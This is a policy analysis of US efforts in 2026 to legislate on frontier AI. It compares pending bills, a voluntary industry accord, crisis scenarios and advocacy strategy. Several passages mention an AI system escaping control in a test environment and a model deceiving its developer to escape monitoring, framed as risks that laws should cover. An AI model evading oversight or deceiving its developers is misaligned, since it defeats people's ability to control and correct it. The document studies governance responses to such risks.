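Negotiators also argued about who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The Commerce Department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Trahan wanted safety work to stay in that department, where the public could see it. A bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, assigned testing to the Energy Department. Trump's June order had given the NSA a leading role. The choice of agency would affect how much the public learned and which congressional committees had oversight.

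Cruz blamed the delay on the lack of a bipartisan agreement, which was only part of the reason. The negotiators never got far enough to find out whether Trump would veto a bill, but even a finished agreement would have needed support from a Speaker and a president who had both said no law was necessary. Either problem would probably have stopped the bill that month. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. They were in the minority and could not set the schedule.

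### The September 29 accord

Johnson said on September 15 that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. The meeting took place on September 29 and produced a voluntary accord. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*).

Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some companies were already taking some of these steps or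 had promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Amodei told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Johnson offered no legislation and said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House task force report obsolete. If he was right, AI proposals go out of date much faster than wiretap bills, some of which were still usable after six years. But Obernolte and Trahan had a newer bill, so Congress did not have to rely on the old report.

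That day Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition could matter if a later law or rule relies on it, but the name change put no limits on developers.

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to deal with the AI companies. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

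The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published commitments that the six companies had made to the force. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

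### Compared with autumn 2001

| | Autumn 2001 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Nearly 3,000 | None reported from the break-ins |
| Agreement about the cause | Broad agreement that foreign terrorists were to blame | Leaders disagreed about whether there was a serious danger |
| Presidential support | Bush wanted a law within days | Trump opposed restrictions |
| Existing text | Bills, laws and requests going back to 1995 | Several bills, but no public text of the Senate draft |
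| Organized opposition | Civil liberties groups with few votes | Republican leaders; critics of preemption |

The number of deaths is the most obvious difference, but it cannot explain everything. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, the House still refused to widen wiretap powers. A deadly AI incident would make it harder to call the danger a hoax, but people could still disagree about the remedy.

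People responding to the 2026 incidents disagreed about what had gone wrong. Trump talked mostly about catching people who misuse AI. Amodei said the technology itself carried real risks. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research center on the internet, blamed competition between companies and wanted them to face legal liability. Each explanation leads to a different law, whereas in 2001 lawmakers could present a long list of measures as a response to terrorism.

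Presidential support probably mattered most. Congress passed no major post-9/11 law while the president openly opposed having such a law, and the proposal for a homeland security department stalled until Bush changed his mind. Presidential support does not guarantee a law, however, as Clinton found in 1996.

A shortage of text was less of a problem, since the Senate negotiators could have borrowed from the House's detailed bill. But they had not settled the questions that any bill would have to answer. In 2001, many of the arguments over such questions in the anti-terrorism bills had already taken place.

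### A closed window or a substitute for legislation

One reading is that a policy window opened in early September and closed within three weeks. Two of Kingdon's reasons for closure apply: no single alternative emerged, and senators such as Barrasso concluded that the effort would fail. The Senate talks had stalled before the companies signed the accord, which supports this reading. But Johnson had already announced the White House meeting, so senators knew that some other response was coming.

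The other reading is that executive action took the place of a law. The Commerce Department had already kept two models off the market in June, much as the blocking power in the Senate draft would allow. The NSA was evaluating models, and the companies had promised audits. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation.

This reading helps explain why Trump saw no need for a bill. In 2001 the Justice Department needed Congress because agents could not lawfully use new surveillance powers without statutory authority. In 2026 the administration had found a way under existing law to stop a release. The Senate draft would have let companies challenge such decisions in court, so it would have limited the government as well as the developers. Kingdon's model largely leaves out whether an administration can get what it wants without a new law.

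But the substitute is incomplete. It contains no duty of care, the companies can abandon their promises, and a later president can revoke the orders. The first reading better explains why the Senate produced no bill in September, and the second better explains why the White House felt able to do without one.

The lame-duck session could still change the result. The new Congress elected on November 3 takes office on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills expire. Congress completed both the homeland security law and the intelligence law in lame-duck sessions, but by then at least one chamber had passed a version of each bill and the president wanted to sign it.

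Members of Congress can now check the companies' progress against the accord's dates, much as they could check Bush's 2004 executive orders against the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The first date is December 31, when the auditors are due.

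## Which AI proposals could be enacted in a crisis, as of December 2026

When the Senate talks stalled in September, the negotiators had not published their bill. By December 3, three detailed texts for regulating frontier models were public: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced in the Senate; and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, released by three House members. Congress would have plenty of statutory language to use in a crisis this winter. But none of the lead sponsors chairs a committee or leads a party, and the bills depend partly on auditors and testing methods that do not exist yet.

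### Three federal bills

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws, and Trahan agreed partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. In June they published a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft also covered education, research and the workforce. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor.

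On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, limited to frontier models. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, supported the new version. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan said such criticism had improved the bill and that Congress had to act "before the next major incident". This softening up, from draft through objections to rewritten bill, took seven weeks. Progress then slowed. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee markup in September, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

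The July bill sorts developers by size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A company that also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly outside audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, these auditors would check only whether the company followed its own plan. The largest developers would need a federally licensed auditor, who would judge whether their safety practices were good enough.

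The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if a catastrophic risk were imminent. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the developer would decide whether to release a risky model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that companies have a strong incentive to release them.

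The sponsors changed their minds twice about state law. Only the June draft limited preemption to three years. The July bill would have overridden fewer state powers, but permanently. The same group objected that states would lose those powers at once, while a market for auditors would take years to develop. In November, Trahan published a version that leaves stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Trahan may have answered one set of objections and lost the bill's most important Republican by doing so.

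In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would go further by requiring developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model.

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) have proposed the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and federal standards that states could exceed. The sponsors released the outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2 but have not introduced a bill.

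The table relies mainly on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The starting times for FRONTIER and MONITOR are estimates based on the work each would require.

| | FRONTIER, November version | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 5 | Revised text published; July version never left committee | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
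| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Liability | No comparable new rules | No comparable new rules | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
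| Automated AI research | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI could limit the pace and require human oversight |
| When it could start | Emergency power early; audits after rules and licensing | After a new regulator can process applications | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

Unlike the Senate negotiators' draft, none of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues see the change as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change shows what these sponsors now want, but no Republican leader has agreed to it.

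SAFE is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, and the only one that directly addresses AI systems that help build their successors. Under SAFE, CAISI could limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow, or the resources that go into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A company would probably ask a court whether such general wording allows a ban, so supporters who want that power would do better to state it explicitly.

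Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait SAFE's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But the government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the severe-risk tests, comparable safety reports and outside audits in a similar OpenAI proposal all rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. FRONTIER and MONITOR have the same problem, since licensing auditors means little until regulators know what a competent audit involves.

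### Narrower proposals

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some would do one part of what the three larger bills attempt, and a few of these are more likely to pass because they are narrower.

Three large states already have laws on AI transparency, published safety plans and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three, which are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. New York requires reports within 72 hours. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that violations of the California law can cost up to $1 million each and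 that the law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

Congress could copy much of this. A House bill of June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). But the definitions need care. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June version of FRONTIER would have counted some incidents that harmed nobody, which the state laws do not, but left out a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. That omission would look like a serious mistake if an AI system escaped.

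California may soon move ahead again. On November 18 the state published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards and stronger oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Independent audits have unusually broad support in principle. FRONTIER and MONITOR include them, and the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even with that condition, an evaluator might be lenient with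 a client it hoped to keep.

The same draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The harm would also have to exceed the same thresholds as in FRONTIER. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June without having to meet such a test. But clear limits would also protect companies from arbitrary orders, and a Congress suspicious of the administration might want them.

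Stricter chip export controls could pass as part of the annual defense bill. Congress was considering adding them on December 3, while lawmakers sought Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun. That week, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about the diversion. The scandal has given supporters of chip controls a small policy window without an AI disaster.

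Proposals to screen synthetic DNA orders have been in preparation for longer. Many suppliers already voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying them. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the policy. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department make screening mandatory.

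Developer liability is less settled. Besides the rules in SAFE, a House Democrat proposed a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, Maria Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Liability rules would not need a new agency, because courts would apply them. But lawsuits come after the damage, and companies would fight hard over who is responsible when a criminal misuses a model.

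Proposals to pause AI development or ban superintelligence have the least usable text. SAFE's limits on the pace of development come closest. A bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days and fine companies at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. The department would also have to assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned about human extinction, welcomes this requirement. But Congress would get the plan only after 360 days and would then have to pass another law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

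A smaller bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could enforce a pause, because they could not otherwise tell whether companies and other countries were complying.

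Two other bills are directly relevant to an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require companies to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The other bill would help AI companies and security researchers share information about threats, including attempts by foreign rivals to copy a model by training on its answers. Sen. Adam Schiff announced it in July with a Republican senator and a House member from each party (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

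### How ready each proposal is

The table applies the six tests to the proposals as they stood on December 5. Each "fits cause" entry gives the crisis that supporters could most convincingly connect to the proposal.

| Proposal | Text | Sponsor | Objections met | Fits cause | Agency able | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, November version | Yes: third version | Partly: Trahan sits on the main House committee | Partly: states satisfied, Obernolte not on board | Yes: cyberattack with a covered model | Partly: orders are feasible, audits are not ready | No: none arranged |
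| MONITOR | Yes: introduced | No: one minority-party senator leads it | No: requires the licensing that Trump's June order disclaimed | Partly: misuse of a released model | No: must approve models before release | No: none arranged |
| SAFE | Yes: discussion draft | No: bipartisan, but no chair or leader | Partly: delayed start, but disputed liability | Yes: escape | Partly: orders are feasible, evaluators are not hired | No: none arranged |
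| Incident reports and safety plans | Yes: three state laws | Partly: several members, no leader | Partly: companies already report to states, but preemption is disputed | Yes: any of the three | Yes: needs a reporting office | Partly: short enough to attach |
| Independent audits | Yes: several versions | Partly: White House wants voluntary audits | Partly: companies accept audits, terms disputed | Partly: would not stop an attack under way | No: methods and licensing are missing | No: none arranged |
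| Chip export controls | Yes: provisions under discussion | Partly: depends on Trump | Partly: Nvidia is weaker, but sales matter | Partly: if China is involved | Yes: Commerce already runs controls | Yes: defense bill |
| DNA screening | Yes: Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Partly: influential senators, no White House campaign | Partly: many suppliers already screen | Yes: biological misuse | Partly: tools exist, enforcement does not | Partly: could join a health or defense bill |
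| Developer liability | Yes: SAFE and a House draft | No: no chair or leader | No: companies dispute responsibility | Partly: compensates victims later | Yes: courts | No: none arranged |
| Pause or ban | Partly: limits in SAFE, no complete ban | No: president opposed | No: China could continue | Yes: escape | No: no means of checking compliance | No: none arranged |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes: introduced in July | No: two members without a leadership post behind them | No: gives the government the disputed power | Yes: escape | Partly: companies must build the controls | No: none arranged |
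| Sharing threat information | Yes: bill in both chambers | Partly: both parties, no leader | Yes: antitrust safeguards and few new duties | Yes: cyberattack | Yes: companies do most of the work | Partly: short enough to attach |

Sharing threat information clearly passes four tests, more than any other proposal, and incident reporting and chip controls clearly pass three each. By the rule of thumb from the earlier cases, these three would be the most likely to be enacted. But no proposal clearly passes the sponsor test, which best separated success from failure after September 11, so an endorsement by Trump would change more entries than another year of drafting.

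The scores also favor bills that do little. An information-sharing bill scores well partly because it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and the Kyl–Feinstein bill of 2000 had a similar advantage. MONITOR and SAFE would impose much stronger duties, so there is more in them to argue about. Someone who wants strong rules would need to consider what a proposal would accomplish as well as how easily it could pass.

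Some ratings will soon change. Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will retake Congress in January. Trahan would then be in the majority on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cantwell would be in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. FRONTIER's sponsor rating could rise to a clear yes if the new chairman of Trahan's committee adopted the bill. A Democratic majority would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature.

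### Which crisis would help which proposal

A major cyberattack would help the most proposals, because it could be sudden, hit particular places and be unmistakably an attack on the country. Congress could take up threat sharing and incident reporting at once. Support for an emergency power to suspend models would depend on what the attackers used. If they used an American frontier model, FRONTIER and SAFE would fit well. If they used a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the July version of FRONTIER might not cover it. If they used a freely downloadable Chinese model, an order to an American company would have no effect on it, and supporters of chip controls would probably have the stronger argument.

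A biological attack would favor proposals to screen DNA orders. Supporters would need to show only that the attackers had ordered genetic material, not that AI had helped them. This would be a considerable advantage, because investigators might take weeks to decide whether an outbreak was deliberate and longer to reconstruct what someone had asked a chatbot. The outbreak's slow start could also make it a weaker focusing event, as happened with COVID-19. Screening would not have stopped attackers who stole a natural pathogen from a laboratory, but Congress might pass it anyway because the connection would look convincing to most people.

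The three federal bills offer a second defense against AI misuse in biology by testing whether models give dangerous help. Regulators could block a model that failed. But this requires a reliable test, whereas DNA suppliers already know how to check an order.

A crisis in which an AI system escaped control would help SAFE most. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test environment, before any release, so approval required only at release would have come too late. SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. The July version of FRONTIER would let the government suspend development, and Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He attempted this coupling within weeks of the break-in.

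The Kill Switch Act might be most useful before a model escapes or in the first minutes afterward, even though it would look like the obvious response to any escape. A company can stop a model running on its own machines, but that would not necessarily stop a copy running on someone else's. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that a law can authorize a shutdown in one sentence without settling what evidence is enough, who decides, or whether the procedure works. Agencies and companies could rehearse those decisions now.

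A pause would also gain support after an escape, especially if several companies reported similar failures. But Congress could more easily order a short suspension of one model than a general pause with no agreed end. Supporters of a pause could use a suspension as a first step if they had already written the conditions for resuming work.

### A cyberattack in February 2027

Suppose that on Monday, February 8, 2027, criminals use an American company's frontier model to wipe computers at hospitals and power companies in a dozen states. Some patients die because doctors cannot see their records or operate equipment. Within three days the company finds the attackers' accounts, and the FBI confirms that the model wrote most of the attack software. The president asks for legislation. The PATRIOT Act was signed 45 days after the September 11 attacks. At that pace, he would sign a law on March 25.

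The executive branch would act before Congress. In the first week, the Commerce Department could use export controls to force the company to withdraw the model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The White House could tell federal agencies to stop using it and press the six companies in the accord for stricter controls. Homeland Security could order civilian federal agencies, but not private hospitals, to secure their networks. If the criminals were abroad, the Treasury could impose sanctions under existing powers.

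These measures could be taken quickly, but their limits are uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that the government's secret testing framework leaves even the list of covered models unclear. A company could also ask a court whether export controls allow the government to keep a model from American customers. Quick executive action could reduce the pressure to legislate, as it may have done in September 2026. The example would end in a law only if the president wanted to do more than he could without Congress.

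If a crisis came after the new Congress convened in January 2027, the AI bills of 2026 would have expired. Those reintroduced in January would already have a bill number, cosponsors and perhaps a hearing date. Sponsors could refile the others in a day, but those bills would have to compete for attention with all the other AI proposals.

By about the tenth day, the House Energy and Commerce Committee would probably choose FRONTIER as the base for its bill. FRONTIER has a sponsor on the committee, and companies and advocates have argued over its main parts since June. The committee could shorten it by leaving audit details to later rules. SAFE would be the best source of amendments, particularly on emergency orders and liability. In the Senate, Cantwell might begin from her own framework, to which the bill on threat information could easily be added. MONITOR would appeal to senators who wanted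 to require a license before release, but a licensing system would take longer to build and draw more Republican objections.

The hardest bargaining, over state law, would probably begin in the third week. Republicans and companies could demand a national standard in return for the votes needed to pass the Senate. Democrats could respond with the three-year limit from the June 2026 draft, or offer to override state rules only on subjects the federal law covers. Anthropic's draft would give companies a finished alternative on the emergency power, and they could propose its imminent-danger test as an amendment while members of Congress were still writing their own.

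Hashim fears that a law like Anthropic's draft would close the policy window and prevent stronger rules. Supporters of strong rules would be safer seeking a narrow emergency power that takes effect immediately and expires after two or three years, along with permanent incident reporting. Congress could take up the unfinished issues when the emergency power comes up for renewal.

In the fifth week, leaders might attach the agreed text to an emergency funding bill for hospitals and utilities, as House leaders attached REAL ID to a bill funding the troops. The House could pass the bill under suspension of the rules, but a single objection in the Senate could delay it by several days. The negotiators would therefore need to finish by about March 18 to stay within the 45 days.

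The timings below are estimates for a law signed on March 25.

| Measure | Likely source | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks | Schiff's July bill | Immediately |
| Suspending a dangerous model | FRONTIER or SAFE | Immediately, under temporary procedures |
| Reporting serious incidents | FRONTIER and state laws | Within days, using existing state forms |
| Liability for later incidents | SAFE | Immediately, if it survived the bargaining |
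| Publishing safety plans | FRONTIER and state laws | Within weeks for companies already covered by California law |
| Licensed independent audits | FRONTIER or MONITOR | A year or more |
| Government evaluators and safety standards | SAFE | September 2028, under the draft's 18-month delay |

The table assumes that Congress accepts rough temporary rules. That would be reasonable for incident reports, because an agency can correct a poor form later. But wrongly suspending a model could cost its developer a lot of money and disrupt customers who depend on it, so even a temporary order should state the evidence and let the company challenge it within days. The Energy Department program in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have a 90-day deadline, which would fall in late June, so it could not help with the immediate attack either.

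Under the SAFE draft, most measures would start about six weeks before the 2028 presidential election. Congress could shorten the 18-month delay to six months, but that would not produce qualified evaluators. The TSA met its deadline in 2002, but it could train most screeners fairly quickly. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the companies being tested want to hire many of them. It would be more realistic to start with the few most capable models, using existing CAISI and NSA staff, and phase in the rest of the system as the government hired more evaluators.

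## What advocates can prepare, and the case against relying on a crisis

If Congress had 45 days to pass an AI law, as in the February 2027 example, its members would spend most of that time bargaining and have little left for writing definitions, recruiting evaluators or finding out what an agency could handle. Advocates and officials could do much of this work beforehand, and several authors have suggested how. These authors rely on a few past crises, and some of their best examples are ordinary legislation.

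### The advice and its evidence

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper on international agreements from the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews and compare the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that crises mostly give more power to existing institutions. Central banks and finance ministries could act at once in 2008, whereas the World Health Organization could not enforce a common response to COVID-19. The researchers therefore want governments to give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and to decide in advance what would trigger emergency powers. They also want diplomats to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements, in sections that negotiators can use separately.

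Their model for such an agreement is a US-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The draft was ready years before governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. It became useful because governments' positions had changed, not because of a disaster. The three main cases also cannot show how often preparation works, since the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. WannaCry fits the advice rather poorly, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the national response well even though it was new.

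The newsletter theoptionspace reaches similar conclusions from nuclear accidents and the damage to the ozone layer. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and both sides of the Cold War as members. The agency still existed in 2011, but after the Fukushima accident, which received the same maximum severity rating, governments adopted only a non-binding plan. The more useful finding is that a smaller crisis can leave behind an institution that people need in the next one. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies created a body to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association.

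In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm advises advocates to spend years getting to know congressional staff, because members of Congress listen first to people they trust. The blogger also recommends circulating proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. gabsherm calls this a hypothesis and supports it with three precedents: the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. As gabsherm acknowledges, the proposals in all three cases came from people inside government, so the precedents are weak evidence that the approach would work for outside advocates.

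The Treasury wrote a contingency plan for a bank rescue in April 2008, but it wrote its three-page bill in September, during the panic. gabsherm misdates that proposal to months before the crisis and writes that the rescue's terms came largely from it. The bill anchored the negotiation, since Congress kept its figure of $700 billion, but it also barred courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions, which gave opponents an easy target. The House voted down a longer, amended version before Congress passed a third. An advocate's short text should include safeguards.

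In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) focus less on particular bills than on building governments' capacity to regulate AI before they decide how much to regulate. They propose reporting duties for companies, protection for whistleblowers, more money and a wider mandate for CAISI, and a reserve corps of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They argue that recruiting these experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years. They also think the burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned, about five companies would have sent the government one email every few months. Winter and Bullock argue mostly from the history of technology regulation and have not tested their strategy, but it would be useful even if no crisis came.

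Contributors to AI safety forums have proposed playbooks for a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a much larger danger. A playbook would settle who explains the event to the public, who briefs officials and which measure they ask for in the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. The evidence that such planning helps is anecdotal. Some people who had made similar plans reportedly found them helpful after the Hugging Face break-in.

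### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

gabsherm's cyber example deserves a closer look. In the defense bill for 2019, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to find a strategy against major cyberattacks. Four sitting members of Congress served on it, including its two chairmen, Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Its leaders told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they had turned these into 54 legislative proposals and shared them with the committees responsible for each subject. The drafts appeared that July in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020).

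By December, negotiators had put 25 of the recommendations into the annual defense bill. FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020), co-written by an adviser to the commission, counts these as 48 percent of the 52 recommendations that needed legislation. It compares that with a historical average of about 31 percent adopted in full for commissions that Congress did not create in response to a disaster. Out of all 82 recommendations, the share was 30 percent, which is about average, though the commission reached it in nine months.

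Many of the provisions were also mild. Of the 27 that FDD lists, 11 ordered a study, review or report, and four more called for a plan or strategy. But the bill created a national cyber director in the White House and let the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issue subpoenas to find the owners of vulnerable systems.

The timing weakens this case as evidence for a crisis strategy. The negotiators released their text on December 3, 2020, ten days before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a software update. The commission therefore had its biggest success without a crisis, by using a bill that Congress passes every year. Third Way's *The Militarization of Cyberspace* reports that the bill contained almost five times as many cyber provisions as the one for 2017, and gives the commission part of the credit.

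Crises did help pass one recommendation left out of the defense bill, a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions SolarWinds, the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, and fears of Russian attacks after the invasion of Ukraine. Supporters failed to get the measure into the next defense bill, then attached it to a large spending bill that President Biden signed on March 15, 2022. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

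gabsherm says that roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations were implemented over five years. That is too high. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, counted 35 percent as fully implemented and another 34 percent as close. The 80 percent probably comes from the previous year, when the figures were 48 and 32 percent. The law firm Wiley Rein also gives 80 percent in *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Successful Run, What’s Left to Do?*, but says it includes recommendations that were only on track. Adding those would have made it 92 percent.

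The drop between the two years matters more than the miscount. About ten recommendations lost their "implemented" status in one year, as the administration cut cybersecurity staff and closed an intelligence center that the commission had wanted to strengthen. Advocates who get a law passed may have to keep defending its budget.

The reporting law has had a different problem. Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covered. The final rule was due in the fall of 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies objected that the agency's proposal covered too many of them, duplicated other rules and would flood officials with reports of minor incidents. CISA missed that deadline and then the September 2026 target reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).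 On November 10, the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four and a half years after Biden signed the law, its reporting duty had still not taken effect.

### Work to do before a crisis

Advocates need each proposal in two lengths. The long version is a complete bill with definitions and changes to existing law. The short version is two or three pages long and covers one power or duty, so that a senator can offer it as an amendment, as Orrin Hatch was ready to do in 2001. For AI, the short texts might cover incident reports, a temporary power to suspend a model, and money for evaluators. Someone has to revise them for each new Congress and whenever changes in the technology make a definition outdated.

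Sponsors should come from both parties and, if possible, from the committee that would handle the bill. The Solarium Commission had an unusual advantage because legislators helped write its recommendations and then sponsored them. An outside group can do something similar by asking committee staff to help shape a draft before anyone introduces it. The group should know several people in each office, since staff change jobs and members lose elections. It should also build relationships in the White House and the departments. AI legislation stalled in 2026 largely because the president opposed it, and a group with contacts only in Congress could do little about that.

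Advocates can prepare a reply and a fallback amendment for every serious objection. If companies say a suspension power gives officials too much discretion, the amendment could require a judge to review each order within days. If states fear losing their own rules, a one-sentence amendment could preserve them. Better drafting cannot answer some objections, such as those security experts raised to Judd Gregg's encryption plan. In those cases, advocates would do better to fund the missing research.

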